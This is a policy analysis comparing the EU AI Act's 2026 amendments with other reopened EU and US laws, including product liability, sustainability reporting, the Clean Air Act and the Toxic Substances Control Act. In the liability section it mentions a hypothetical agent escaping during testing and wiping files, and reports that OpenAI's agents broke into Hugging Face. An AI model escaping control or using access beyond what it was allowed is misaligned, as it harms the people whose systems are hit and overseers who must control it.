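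The European Parliament and Council made no changes to Articles 51 to 55, which cover classification, documentation, risk assessment, incident reporting and security for general-purpose models. They also left unchanged the Commission's enforcement powers over these models, which took effect as planned on 2 August 2026. The Commission can still update the compute threshold for systemic risk without new legislation, which helps keep the threshold from becoming outdated.

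Under a nearby provision that did change, the Commission can no longer formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. It must instead publish its assessment of whether the code covers the act's duties. The stated reason is that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The change removes a possible way for the Commission to give the Code of Practice more weight, but it does not reduce what the act requires of any developer.

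### Evidence of industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) makes the most detailed case for industry influence. The two groups, which campaign against corporate lobbying, estimate that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) adds that the figures come from the EU's transparency register and that the 2021 total was €97 million. These totals cover the whole industry's lobbying on all EU issues, so they show what companies could afford, not what they spent on the AI omnibus.

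The comparison of texts is more useful. The groups set eight changes from the two digital omnibuses beside what companies had asked for. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven close matches. Three of the eight changes concern the AI Act. The fourth row of the table below, on marking AI-generated content, comes from Niestadt.

| Subject | Companies' request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
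|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems declared not high-risk | DigitalEurope and Dot Europe: no registration | Deleted | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Start of high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards; Meta: pause the act | 6 or 12 months after support is ready, with latest dates | Fixed at the latest dates |
| Sensitive data for detecting bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and models | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
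| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for existing systems | CCIA Europe: 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |

DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and CCIA Europe are trade associations whose members include the largest American technology companies.

The matches are real, but the method tends to find them because it starts from changes the Commission proposed and looks for companies that had wanted them. This leaves out most of the requests that failed. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems and the databases, and Meta wanted a pause in implementing and enforcing the whole act, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission proposed neither. A match can also arise because a request followed the Commission's proposal. CCIA Europe asked lawmakers for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and got them, but the Commission had already named those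 dates as the latest possible ones.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the act for two years. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. This reversal is better evidence of the companies' influence than similar wording is, although delays to the technical standards could also explain it.

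In the same period, the US administration was pushing the Commission harder to change its rules on AI and online platforms, according to Kroet's (2025) *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the administration backed the industry's campaign for a delay. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, denied that Brussels was responding to American pressure and said it wanted to help European start-ups and small firms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission accused of massive rollback of digital protections*.

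European politicians wanted lighter rules too. European Newsroom's *Simplification or setback* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for less strict digital regulation the day before the proposal. In October, the heads of all the member states' governments had asked for more simplification packages. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed the proposal and said it included many of the measures the forum had called for. Pressure from American companies is therefore at best a partial explanation for the changes. Governments may have been repeating what companies told them, but that is hard to tell from the outside.

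Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament in the current term, up from one in the previous term, and warned of an alliance between Meta and the far right. The Patriots' refusal to support the final text does not fit that warning well, though members may have had reasons unrelated to Meta.

### Supporters and critics

The Commission's best argument is that a duty protects no one if companies cannot yet comply with it. Until the standards exist, companies would pay lawyers to guess what they will require and might then have to redo the work. The Council of the EU said the final law increased legal certainty and that its new bans showed innovation need not weaken fundamental rights. Industry groups mostly agreed and asked for more. Two telecommunications associations wanted the high-risk rules to wait until a year after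 the standards were in place. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes a CCIA representative saying that efforts to simplify digital rules "cannot stop here".

Critics objected to the reopening itself as well as to its contents. Shortly before the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions published a letter calling for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's data protection laws. EDRi, a European network of digital rights organisations, called the Commission's plans "a major rollback of EU digital protections". BEUC, which represents consumer organisations, said the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl opposed ending public registration because, they said, it had been agreed in the original negotiations as compensation for letting companies judge their own systems. Dropping registration while keeping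 self-assessment would leave a law that the original majority might never have passed.

Some bodies between the two camps agreed that the late standards were a problem but did not accept that registration was one. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of fixing the act's implementation problems but opposed deleting the registration duty and weakening the training duty. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes both employers and trade unions, supported linking the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. But it wanted to require companies that declare a system not high-risk to register it or notify an authority where necessary.

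### Which changes look like capture

The capture test depends on a law's purpose, the direction of the change and its cause. Purpose is hard to judge here because the AI Act aims both to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to promote the use of AI and support innovation. Almost any cut can be defended as serving the second aim. The assessment below uses protection as the standard because the Commission promised that its changes would not lower it.

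The new bans and the AI Office's wider powers do not meet the test, because they made the law stricter. The duties on general-purpose models do not meet it either, because they did not change. The requirement to mark AI-generated content was delayed briefly, for much less time than CCIA Europe had asked for.

The proposal to end registration comes closest to meeting the test. It would have removed public scrutiny of companies' own judgments, the industry associations had asked for it, and it had nothing to do with late standards. By the Commission's own figures, the savings were tiny. The influence of the associations' requests is still inferred from their match with the proposal, since no document shows that the Commission acted because of them. The proposal did not become law. The Council and Parliament each restored registration in their positions before negotiations between them began,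 which suggests that lawmakers could resist such a change when outside bodies had drawn attention to it. A shorter registration form, which is a small rollback, did survive.

The weaker training duty benefits business, but there is little evidence about what caused the change. The main beneficiaries are the many ordinary companies that use AI, and it is not obvious that technology companies pushed hard for it. The original duty on every employer to ensure "sufficient" knowledge was vague and may have been a poor rule. There is also little evidence about what caused the wider use of sensitive data. Google asked for it, but using the data to find bias also protects people from discrimination, even though it exposes more of their data. Lawmakers restored the stricter test.

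Some delay was warranted, because the standards were late and bodies without a commercial interest supported waiting for them. But that does not justify the length chosen. The Commission never compared a shorter delay with a longer one, or a delay with and without the permanent exemption for systems sold in the meantime. These comparisons belonged in an impact assessment, but there was none. Without them, it is impossible to say how much of the 16-month delay for sensitive uses was necessary and how much was a concession to companies.

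The definition of "safety component" is also unresolved. On 12 March 2026, business associations wrote to lawmakers asking them to handle AI in regulated products through the laws for those products, and the final text moved partway toward this. The exception for systems whose failure would endanger people limits the harm. Since the negotiators met in private, it is hard to know whose arguments persuaded them.

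For frontier AI, the result is better than opponents of reopening feared. Lawmakers left the duties on general-purpose models intact, even though the companies with the most at stake had a chance to attack them. Timing probably helped, because those duties already applied and developers had a code of practice to follow, so there was no missing standard to justify a delay. But lawmakers did weaken the training duty, which also applied already. The duties on general-purpose models could also be challenged again, because the fitness check now covers the cumulative effect of the EU's digital laws and could lead the Commission to propose reopening the act.

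## What happened to other EU laws that were reopened

The AI Act's amendment is a single case, and it may have gone unusually well or badly. Environmental law offers a longer record. Governments and the Commission have called for cuts to it since the early 1990s, and political scientists have examined the texts of the laws to see what followed.

### Forty-seven reforms of environmental law

Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, picked 19 environmental laws that the Commission or national governments had openly targeted for cuts between 1992 and 2014 and that the EU had then reformed at least once. The laws, which covered subjects such as drinking water, packaging waste and industrial accidents, had gone through 47 reforms in total.

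The researchers compared each version of a law with the one before it. They treated a law as a collection of instruments, such as a pollution limit, a reporting duty or a consultation requirement, and looked for three kinds of change:

- Number: did the reform add or remove instruments?
- Scope: did an instrument cover more or fewer topics or people?
- Settings: did an instrument become stricter or more lenient?

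They asked the same questions about each law as a whole. They coded each outcome as an expansion, a cut, no change or mixed.

Of the 19 laws, 16 lost something in at least one reform. This is weaker evidence against reopening laws than it sounds, because most instruments stayed as they were and expansions outnumbered cuts. Cuts were most common in the number of instruments, where they made up only 12% of outcomes. Gravey and Jordan recorded 28 cuts to individual instruments and only five at the level of a whole law.

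The same reform often removed some policy instruments and added others. When the EU rewrote its 1976 bathing water rules in 2006, it removed 26 instruments, including mandatory values for acidity and dissolved oxygen, and added 10. The rules on shipping waste lost four instruments between 1984 and 2006 and gained 30. The EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act were similarly mixed, adding bans but weakening the training duty.

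Public calls for cuts may have made some difference. Of the 47 reforms, 18 did not follow such a call, and only 6% of their outcomes for number of instruments were cuts. But politicians may have called for cuts to laws that were already in trouble.

The method counts every change equally, which is a weakness when applying it to frontier AI. A frontier AI law that lost its outside audit and gained two reporting forms would count as a net expansion, although most people would consider it weaker. Gravey and Jordan also left out enforcement and administrative capacity, so a law that kept all its duties but lost half its inspectors would look unchanged. And they chose laws that politicians had singled out for cuts, which were probably at more risk than most, so their results don't describe EU law in general.

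Environmental law is still a useful comparison for frontier AI rules because both impose costs on a few companies and benefit everyone. *New policy dynamics in more uncertain times?* (Gravey and Jordan, 2021) explains why this attracts politicians who want to cut rules. They can win an industry's support without losing voters, especially when voters are worried about jobs. By that reasoning, environmental rules should have been easy to cut, but for two decades the EU mostly did not cut them.

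### Why the EU cut so little before 2016

*Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2019), a follow-up study, used official documents and 17 interviews to find out why. It considered three explanations: politicians did not mean what they said, they could not agree on what to cut, or the public stopped them.

Many efforts to cut EU laws in the 1990s were largely symbolic. In 1992 the British government, which then held the Council's presidency, asked the Commission to list laws to cut. The Commission named 20 proposals for new laws that it could drop, but offered only to update existing laws. Dissatisfied, the British government drew up its own list of 37 existing laws to repeal or weaken. Later attempts were more serious but ran into disagreement. In 2001 the Commission set out to cut the number of existing laws by 25% by 2005. It missed the target and blamed the Council and Parliament.

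Public opposition decided only one case, the Commission's review of the birds and habitats directives, the EU's two main nature laws. Environmental groups organised a campaign called Nature Alert, and more than 500,000 people responded to the consultation in support of the laws. In December 2016 the Commission declared the directives "fit for purpose" and did not reopen them.

These studies also show how a legislature can lower its ambitions while leaving old laws alone. Burns, Eckersley and Tobin (2019), in *EU environmental policy in times of crisis*, rated 68 environmental proposals made by the Commission between 2004 and 2014 on a five-point scale, where 2 meant no change and 1 meant a weaker law. Before the 2009 elections, 2 of 36 proposals weakened existing protection. Afterwards 6 of 32 did, and the average score fell from 3.00 to 2.34. Parliament and the Council then strengthened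 the proposals slightly in both periods, so the decline came mainly from the Commission's proposals. Interviewees disagreed about whether the cause was the financial crisis, the arrival of poorer member states or a shortage of unregulated problems.

*Still an entrepreneur?* (Steinebach and Knill, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about clean air and water. It traced a slump in EU rule-making in these areas after 2010 to the Commission. Old rules stayed in force but no longer kept up with the science. Gravey and Jordan point out that EU air rules became stricter over the decades but still fell behind the World Health Organization's guidelines, which tightened faster. Researchers call this "dismantling by default". The compute threshold that no longer catches dangerous models is another example.

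None of these studies covers the 2020s, and three conditions that protected the old laws have since changed. First, the Commission resisted cuts, at least in the 1990s, but Gravey and Jordan warned in 2019 that it had started to support them, leaving the greener member states and Parliament as "a much-diminished coalition" of defenders. Second, the 2024 elections moved Parliament to the right. Eunews (2025), an Italian news site openly critical of the change, described the centre-right's leader, Manfred Weber, as leading a crusade against green laws that his own party had helped build five years earlier. Third, the Commission now amends laws in packages. EPICENTER's *Red Tape Neatly Folded* (2026), a review by a network of free-market think tanks, describes an environmental omnibus of six legislative proposals covering industry, waste and planning.

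The finding that cuts were rare between 1992 and 2016 is therefore weak evidence about what happens to laws the EU reopens now. It does show that a law can be reopened without being weakened.

### Weakening a law without reopening it

Many EU laws leave important details to the Commission, which sets them through secondary rules called delegated acts and implementing acts. These rules can weaken a law even when legislators protect its text.

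In *Many faces of dismantling*, Pollex and Lenschow examined the EU's ecolabel for greener products and its ecodesign rules, which set energy and environmental requirements for goods such as appliances. After the financial crisis, the Commission gave priority to economic growth and used its power over the details to ease the pressure on producers, while the laws themselves hardly changed. A count of amendments, such as Gravey and Jordan's, misses this kind of change.

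The Commission can also weaken a law by not writing the secondary rules that fill in its details. In 2025 it reviewed those it still had to write and designated around 60 as non-priority, meaning it will no longer actively pursue them, according to ERP's *Green Deal* (2025), a summary by a recycling company. Nearly 200 others kept their priority. The non-priority rules include mandatory green criteria for public purchases of packaging, which lawmakers had provided for in a regulation adopted only months earlier. Agence Europe's *Jessika Roswall plans to reduce delegated and implementing acts* reports that Roswall, the environment commissioner, also told members of Parliament that her department intended to write a third fewer new secondary rules.

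The European Commission has a reasonable argument for writing fewer secondary rules, which is that they can make EU law "too long, complex and costly". It has promised to ask for powers to write them only where strictly necessary. But guidance and secondary rules can also make it unnecessary to reopen a law. When the Commission prepared its environmental omnibus, it found that it could deal with some of the complaints it had received through guidelines or implementing measures, sometimes faster than through legislation.

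The lesson for frontier AI is that a duty set out in full in the statute is harder to weaken quietly, though also harder to update. If a statute instead requires developers to undergo outside audits "as specified" in a later act, the duty depends on someone writing that act, and that act can go unwritten without a vote. The AI Act's late technical standards had a similar effect on its high-risk rules.

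### Product liability, extended to software

In 1985 the European Community adopted a directive that made manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they had not been careless. Member states must write directives into their own national law. It was unclear whether software counted as a product. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a replacement. The changes were so extensive that lawmakers repealed the directive and adopted a new text instead of amending it, but in substance they reopened an existing law.

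The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Manufacturers remain responsible after the sale as long as they can still supply updates. Victims can claim for medically recognised psychological harm and destroyed data as well as physical injury. The rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

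The revision clearly expanded the law, and the reasons lawmakers gave help explain why. Under the old directive, injured people had struggled to gather evidence about complex products, and businesses had not known where they stood. Both had something to gain from a change. The old law had also fallen far behind technology, so many lawmakers could prefer updating it to leaving it alone.

The directive has limits that matter for frontier AI. It compensates only natural persons, so a company cannot claim under it when an AI agent damages its systems. It excludes purely economic losses, discrimination, and free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states may adopt neither stricter nor looser rules on matters it covers. It also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service commercially. If an agent escapes during a test of an unreleased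 model and wipes someone's files, the victim would probably have to rely on other law.

The Commission had proposed a second directive in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to fill part of this gap. It would have helped victims prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused their harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive but there was "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The two accounts are compatible, since a proposal with little support in the Council is easier to drop.

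Of two proposals on the same subject from the same year, lawmakers adopted the one that updated an old law, and the stand-alone one failed. One pair is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that new laws are the safer route. If a proposal for a new law fails, there is no earlier version to fall back on, whereas the 1985 directive would have stayed in force if its revision had failed.

Parliament is now divided over whether to revive the AI Liability Directive. Socialists and Greens want to, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the act's fines punish companies without compensating anyone. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replies that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules and that Europe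 is falling behind American and Chinese developers.

Recent incidents have strengthened the case for new rules. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Axel Voss, a German conservative, has called for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements, so the centre-right is not united against liability rules. The debate is now partly about harm during testing, before any commercial release (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), which is where the revised directive is weakest.

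### Sustainability reporting and due diligence

The Commission's first omnibus, in February 2025, reopened two recent laws and shows how much reopening can weaken a law. A 2022 law required large companies to publish information about their environmental and social impact. A 2024 law required very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on them. Most of the companies covered had not yet had to comply with either law.

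The Commission estimated that its proposal would remove about 80% of companies from the reporting law. Lawmakers postponed the duties within two months and then cut further than the Commission had asked. Under the deal that Parliament and the Council struck in December 2025, companies have to report only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. These thresholds are higher than the Commission proposed, so they exempt an even larger share of companies. The negotiators also raised the size thresholds of the due diligence law, which the Commission had left unchanged, from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion.

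Gravey and Jordan would code this as a cut in the scope of whole laws, which was rare in their sample. Parliament and the Council also weakened the proposal in negotiations, which was unusual because they had tended to strengthen environmental proposals, even after the financial crisis.

The Commission prepared this omnibus in a rush that the European Ombudsman later criticised. Still, the decisive votes in 2025 seem to have belonged to lawmakers who wanted less regulation than the law provided, and they would probably have cut it even if the two laws had come up separately. Critics of omnibus bills worry that bundling forces lawmakers to accept cuts they dislike, but lawmakers who disliked these cuts would not have made them deeper.

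Supporters of narrowing the two laws do not regard it as a loss of protection. The European Commission cites a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, to argue that rules have piled up and now limit Europe's competitiveness. By that reasoning, a reporting duty is worth dropping if it costs a mid-sized firm a great deal and gives the public little information. Critics reply that the EU adopted both laws after years of negotiation, then narrowed them before anyone could judge how useful most companies' reports would be.

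### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data. For years EU politicians treated it as almost untouchable. The Commission has now proposed amending it in a second omnibus, alongside its changes to the AI Act. One of the most disputed amendments would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

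The AI omnibus became law in July 2026, but the data omnibus has moved much more slowly. The Council agreed its position only on 21 October 2026, eleven months after the proposal, and Parliament has yet to approve the changes. In the debate the next day, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, attacked the plan to make it easier to use personal data to train AI.

It is too early to say which way the GDPR will move, but the slow pace suggests how much difference a deadline makes. No new GDPR duties take effect on a fixed date, so lawmakers who dislike the proposal can take their time while the existing law continues to protect people. Opponents of the AI omnibus could not do the same because they faced a deadline.

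### What separates the cases

| Law | Years | Why it came up | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and habitats directives | 2014–2016 | Review of regulatory burdens | None | Not reopened |
| Product liability | 2022–2024 | Old law unclear about software | None | Extended |
| Sustainability reporting and due diligence | 2025 | Savings drive | Duties about to reach more companies | Cut sharply |
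| AI Act | 2025–2026 | Savings drive and late standards | August 2026 | Mixed, frontier duties unchanged |
| GDPR | Since 2025 | Savings drive | None | Undecided |

Political timing fits the pattern best. Parliament approved the product liability revision in March 2024, three months before the elections that moved it to the right, and the sharp cuts came afterwards. But Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019, so the same president proposed both the extension and the cuts. The Commission's reason for reopening laws had changed. In 2022 it started from a problem that people had with an old law, and in 2025 from its savings target. Reopening a law to fix a problem can lead to either an extension or cuts, while reopening one to meet a savings target starts with cuts, even if lawmakers later add something, as they did with the AI Act's new bans.

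A deadline seems to affect the speed of changes to a law more than their direction. Both laws with deadlines changed quickly and got postponements, but only one lost most of its scope. The number of laws in a package explains even less. The sustainability omnibus ended up with deeper cuts than the Commission wanted, while the AI omnibus, part of a much larger set of changes, left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

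Which companies bear the costs may matter more. The reporting law applied to tens of thousands of companies across all member states, so every government had domestic firms asking for relief. The duties on frontier models fall on a handful of developers, most of them American. That gave European governments less reason to fight for a change, though a strong European developer such as Mistral could give them more.

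An organised campaign saved the nature laws, but it drew on groups with large memberships and on birds and landscapes that people already cared about. Frontier AI duties do not yet have that kind of public support. Unlike with the nature laws, however, a series of incidents has led even some centre-right politicians to support stricter rules.

Nobody can cleanly separate these causes, because there are so few cases and the three recent ones share a Commission, a Parliament and a savings target. In late 2025 the European Commission counted over €8.6 billion in yearly savings from its first six omnibuses and other simplification measures, against a target of €37.5 billion by the end of its term in 2029. It still has to find the rest, and it has promised to keep "stress testing" the whole body of EU law.

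## What happened to US laws that were reopened or left alone

In the EU, most reopened laws kept their strength until about 2016, and several have lost some of it since. The US also has safety laws that Congress left alone for decades, so its record can show the drawbacks of waiting. The eight laws in the table are a deliberate mixture, so they show what can happen to a law but not how often it happens. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces four of them.

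| Law | Year | What brought it up | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | 1990 | Acid rain, smog and a new president's bill | House 401–25, Senate 89–10 | Strengthened |
| Pesticide limits in food | 1996 | Court ruling against the EPA | House 417–0, Senate unanimous consent | Mixed |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | 2016 | A law that barely worked, and stricter state rules | House 403–12, Senate voice vote | Mixed, mostly stronger |
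| Federal Trade Commission's powers | 1980 | Lapsed authorization and a business backlash | Democratic Congress and president | Weakened |
| Dietary supplements | 1994 | Stricter enforcement by the Food and Drug Administration | No recorded vote | Weakened |
| Bank oversight thresholds | 2018 | Complaints from mid-sized banks | Senate 67–31, House 258–159 | Weakened |
| Clean Water Act | 1995 | New Republican majority | House 240–185, no Senate vote | Unchanged |
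| Endangered Species Act | Since 1992 | Lapsed authorization | Never renewed | Text almost unchanged |

### The Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act's funding authorization expired in 1981, so both chambers of Congress took up the law again. Car makers, utilities and the Reagan administration wanted to relax it. In 1982 John Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the House committee responsible for the law, backed a bill that would have loosened the limits on car exhaust. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, delayed the bill with amendments until it died.

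For the rest of the decade, delay hurt the law's supporters. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the Democratic leader in the Senate, kept acid rain bills off the floor because they would have hurt his state's coal mines. After the 1988 elections he gave up the post to George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain. President George H. W. Bush had promised voters cleaner air and sent Congress a bill in 1989. A year later both chambers passed a much stricter law by wide margins.

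The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act rewrote its rules on hazardous air pollutants, which had hardly worked. Since 1970 the EPA had had to identify these pollutants one at a time and justify a standard for each, and in twenty years it had set standards for only seven. Congress listed 189 in the statute and gave the agency a timetable for regulating their sources. To reduce acid rain, Congress also capped power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions at about half their 1980 total and let plants trade emission allowances. Utilities that could cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances, which softened the industry's opposition.

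The history of the Clean Air Act supports both sides of the argument about reopening laws. If Dingell's bill had reached a vote in 1982, it might well have weakened the act, so supporters were probably right to oppose reopening it that year. But if they had still opposed reopening it in 1989, they would not have got the acid rain programme.

### Pesticides in food

A law can also become stricter without being amended. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which banned processed food from containing any amount of an additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The clause covered some pesticide residues. Chemists later learned to detect traces at least a thousand times smaller, so the same wording applied to more and more products. The EPA ignored negligible risks until 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the clause did not allow this.

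Farmers and pesticide makers now stood to lose products they relied on. Environmental and health groups also objected that the law, though very strict about cancer risk in processed food, let the EPA weigh economic benefits when it set limits for raw food and gave no special protection to children. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 addressed both sides' concerns. It took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and applied a single standard to all food, a "reasonable certainty of no harm". It normally added a tenfold safety margin for children, and it required the EPA to review every existing limit within ten years.

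Losing the zero-risk rule counts as a rollback under the definition used here, but few people at the time thought the public had lost overall, and no House member voted against the bill. As with the EU's product liability directive, both sides disliked the old law enough to accept a new one.

### Drift, and forty years with a weak chemicals law

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used "drift" to describe how a policy's effects change when the world changes but its text stays the same. The federal minimum wage is an example. Congress left it at $7.25 an hour from July 2009, and by the end of 2024 that amount bought about as much as $4.95 had when the rate took effect.

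Hacker predicted that how a policy changes depends on how hard it is for lawmakers to pass a new text and how much discretion the existing text gives the people who run the policy. If lawmakers can act and the policy is flexible, they revise it. If they can act but the old policy is hard to change, they tend to layer a new one on top, much as a stand-alone law does. If lawmakers cannot act, officials with enough discretion can convert the old policy to new uses, which is close to reinterpretation. If officials also have little discretion, the policy drifts. Drift is often deliberate, because people who would lose from an update can block it, and a blocked bill attracts far less attention than a repeal.

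The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals but made that power very hard to use. According to *Chemical Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the EPA had to demonstrate that a chemical posed certain risks before it could make a company supply safety data, but it often needed that data to demonstrate the risks. To restrict a chemical, it also had to prove an "unreasonable risk", weigh costs against benefits and choose the least burdensome remedy.

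By 2013 the EPA had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to restrict five existing chemicals or classes of chemicals, out of tens of thousands on the market. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gave an earlier count of nine, still a tiny share. Meanwhile the official inventory grew from about 62,000 chemicals to about 85,000.

The EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989, the first time it had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to prohibit a dangerous substance, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). In 1991 a federal appeals court struck the ban down, holding that the agency lacked "substantial evidence" for it. After the ruling, the EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the original act, according to Rothschild (2024) in an environmental law review at Harvard. The GAO reported in 2009 that the EU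 and several other countries had by then largely banned asbestos.

Drift explains only part of this failure, because the 1976 law was weak from the beginning and the court weakened it further. Still, Congress could have amended it in response to the ruling in 1992, but did not do so until 2016.

Officials tried to do more under the law's old text. From 2009 the EPA required companies to test 34 chemicals, and in 2012 it listed 83 for risk assessment. The GAO calculated that at its pace then, the agency would need at least ten years to finish those assessments.

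### How the chemicals law finally changed

Democrats introduced a reform bill nearly every year from 2008 to 2013. Republicans and industry opposed all of them, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), an advocacy group that took part in the negotiations. The group thinks the turning point came in 2009, when the chemical industry accepted the need for reform. Several states had started restricting chemicals themselves, and retailers were dropping some products, so companies faced a patchwork of rules even without federal action.

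The first bipartisan bill came in 2013, from Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. Issues in Science and Technology's *Not ’Til the Fat Lady Sings* describes it as severely tilted toward industry and says it would have been a step backward overall. It still became the starting point for serious talks. After Lautenberg's death, Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico led the talks for the Democrats, and three years of bargaining produced a bill that passed the House 403–12.

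*P.L. 114-182* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) lists the changes to the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA must now review new chemicals, which used to be optional. It must also rank existing chemicals and evaluate the worst, and it can't consider cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable. The law no longer requires the agency to choose the least burdensome remedy, a rule that had helped defeat the asbestos ban. The agency can order tests more easily and charge companies larger fees. Congress also added unrelated provisions, including one that made nursing facilities eligible for rural telecommunications subsidies.

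In exchange, industry got stronger federal preemption of state rules. The old law displaced state rules only where the EPA had acted on a chemical, which it rarely did, so states were mostly free to regulate, as the law firm K&L Gates explains. Under the new law, a state generally may not restrict an existing chemical while the EPA is acting on it. Once the EPA finds a chemical safe or restricts it, most new state rules on that chemical have to match the federal decision. Older state rules survive. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future says in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) that the law "unduly infringed" state authority but left states able to lead on many, if not most, chemicals.

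Results have come more slowly than supporters hoped. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines, including all but one of those after the first planning stage for its first ten existing chemicals. By early 2026, the EPA had final rules for five of the ten, and companies and others were still challenging them in court. One of the five, issued in 2024, bans the main form of asbestos still in use, 33 years after the EPA lost the earlier case. If Congress had left the 1976 text alone, the agency would probably have no such ban today.

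Then the law came up again because the EPA's power to charge the fees was due to expire at the end of September 2026. Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer who has long worked on chemicals policy for industry, wrote in the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) that renewing the fees "opens the door" to wider changes. Industry already had a list of changes it wanted. Some environmental groups answered that it was too early to change the law because the courts had hardly begun to interpret its 2016 amendments.

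In January, House Republicans published a draft bill that would speed up approval of new chemicals and limit which health and environmental concerns the EPA could raise, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft House Bill Floats Major Changes to Key US Chemicals Law* (2026). A critic quoted by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell objected that the agency would have to show a chemical was more likely than not to pose an unreasonable risk, whereas the current test is whether it "may" do so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Reforms to TSCA* (2026) presented the changes as repairs to a law the EPA had implemented badly. Democrats on the House subcommittee overwhelmingly opposed the draft, according to Borst's *Hearing shows partisan divide over TSCA reforms* (2026).

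Congress put off the substantive changes and extended the fees to 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought Congress might still renew the fees before the new members arrive but would probably leave the rest of the law alone. The fee provision benefited the EPA, but its expiry date gave the agency's critics an opportunity to ask for concessions, though they have not won any so far.

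### Three laws that lost strength

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, lost more in a similar situation. In 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The Washington Post ridiculed the idea in an editorial that called the agency a "national nanny". Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chair at the time, argued in a lecture (Pertschuk 1981) that the ridicule signaled to advertisers that the agency was fair game and to members of Congress that stopping it carried little political risk.

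Business groups attacked the FTC through its funding. The agency needed Congress to renew its authorization every three years, and *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) calls the authorization bill the agency's "Achilles' heel". By 1980 the FTC had gone three years without a renewal. The renewal it finally got cut its powers over the funeral industry, children's advertising, insurance, product standards and trademarks that had become generic words. It also let the two chambers of Congress veto any new FTC rule.

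The damage was limited. Kintner, Smith and Goldston concluded in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that the commission's basic enforcement powers had not changed. In 1982 Congress used its veto against a rule that would have made used car dealers disclose known defects, but the Supreme Court ruled vetoes of this kind unconstitutional a year later. The provision that bars the commission from reviving its children's advertising rule on the ground that such advertising is unfair is still in the US Code.

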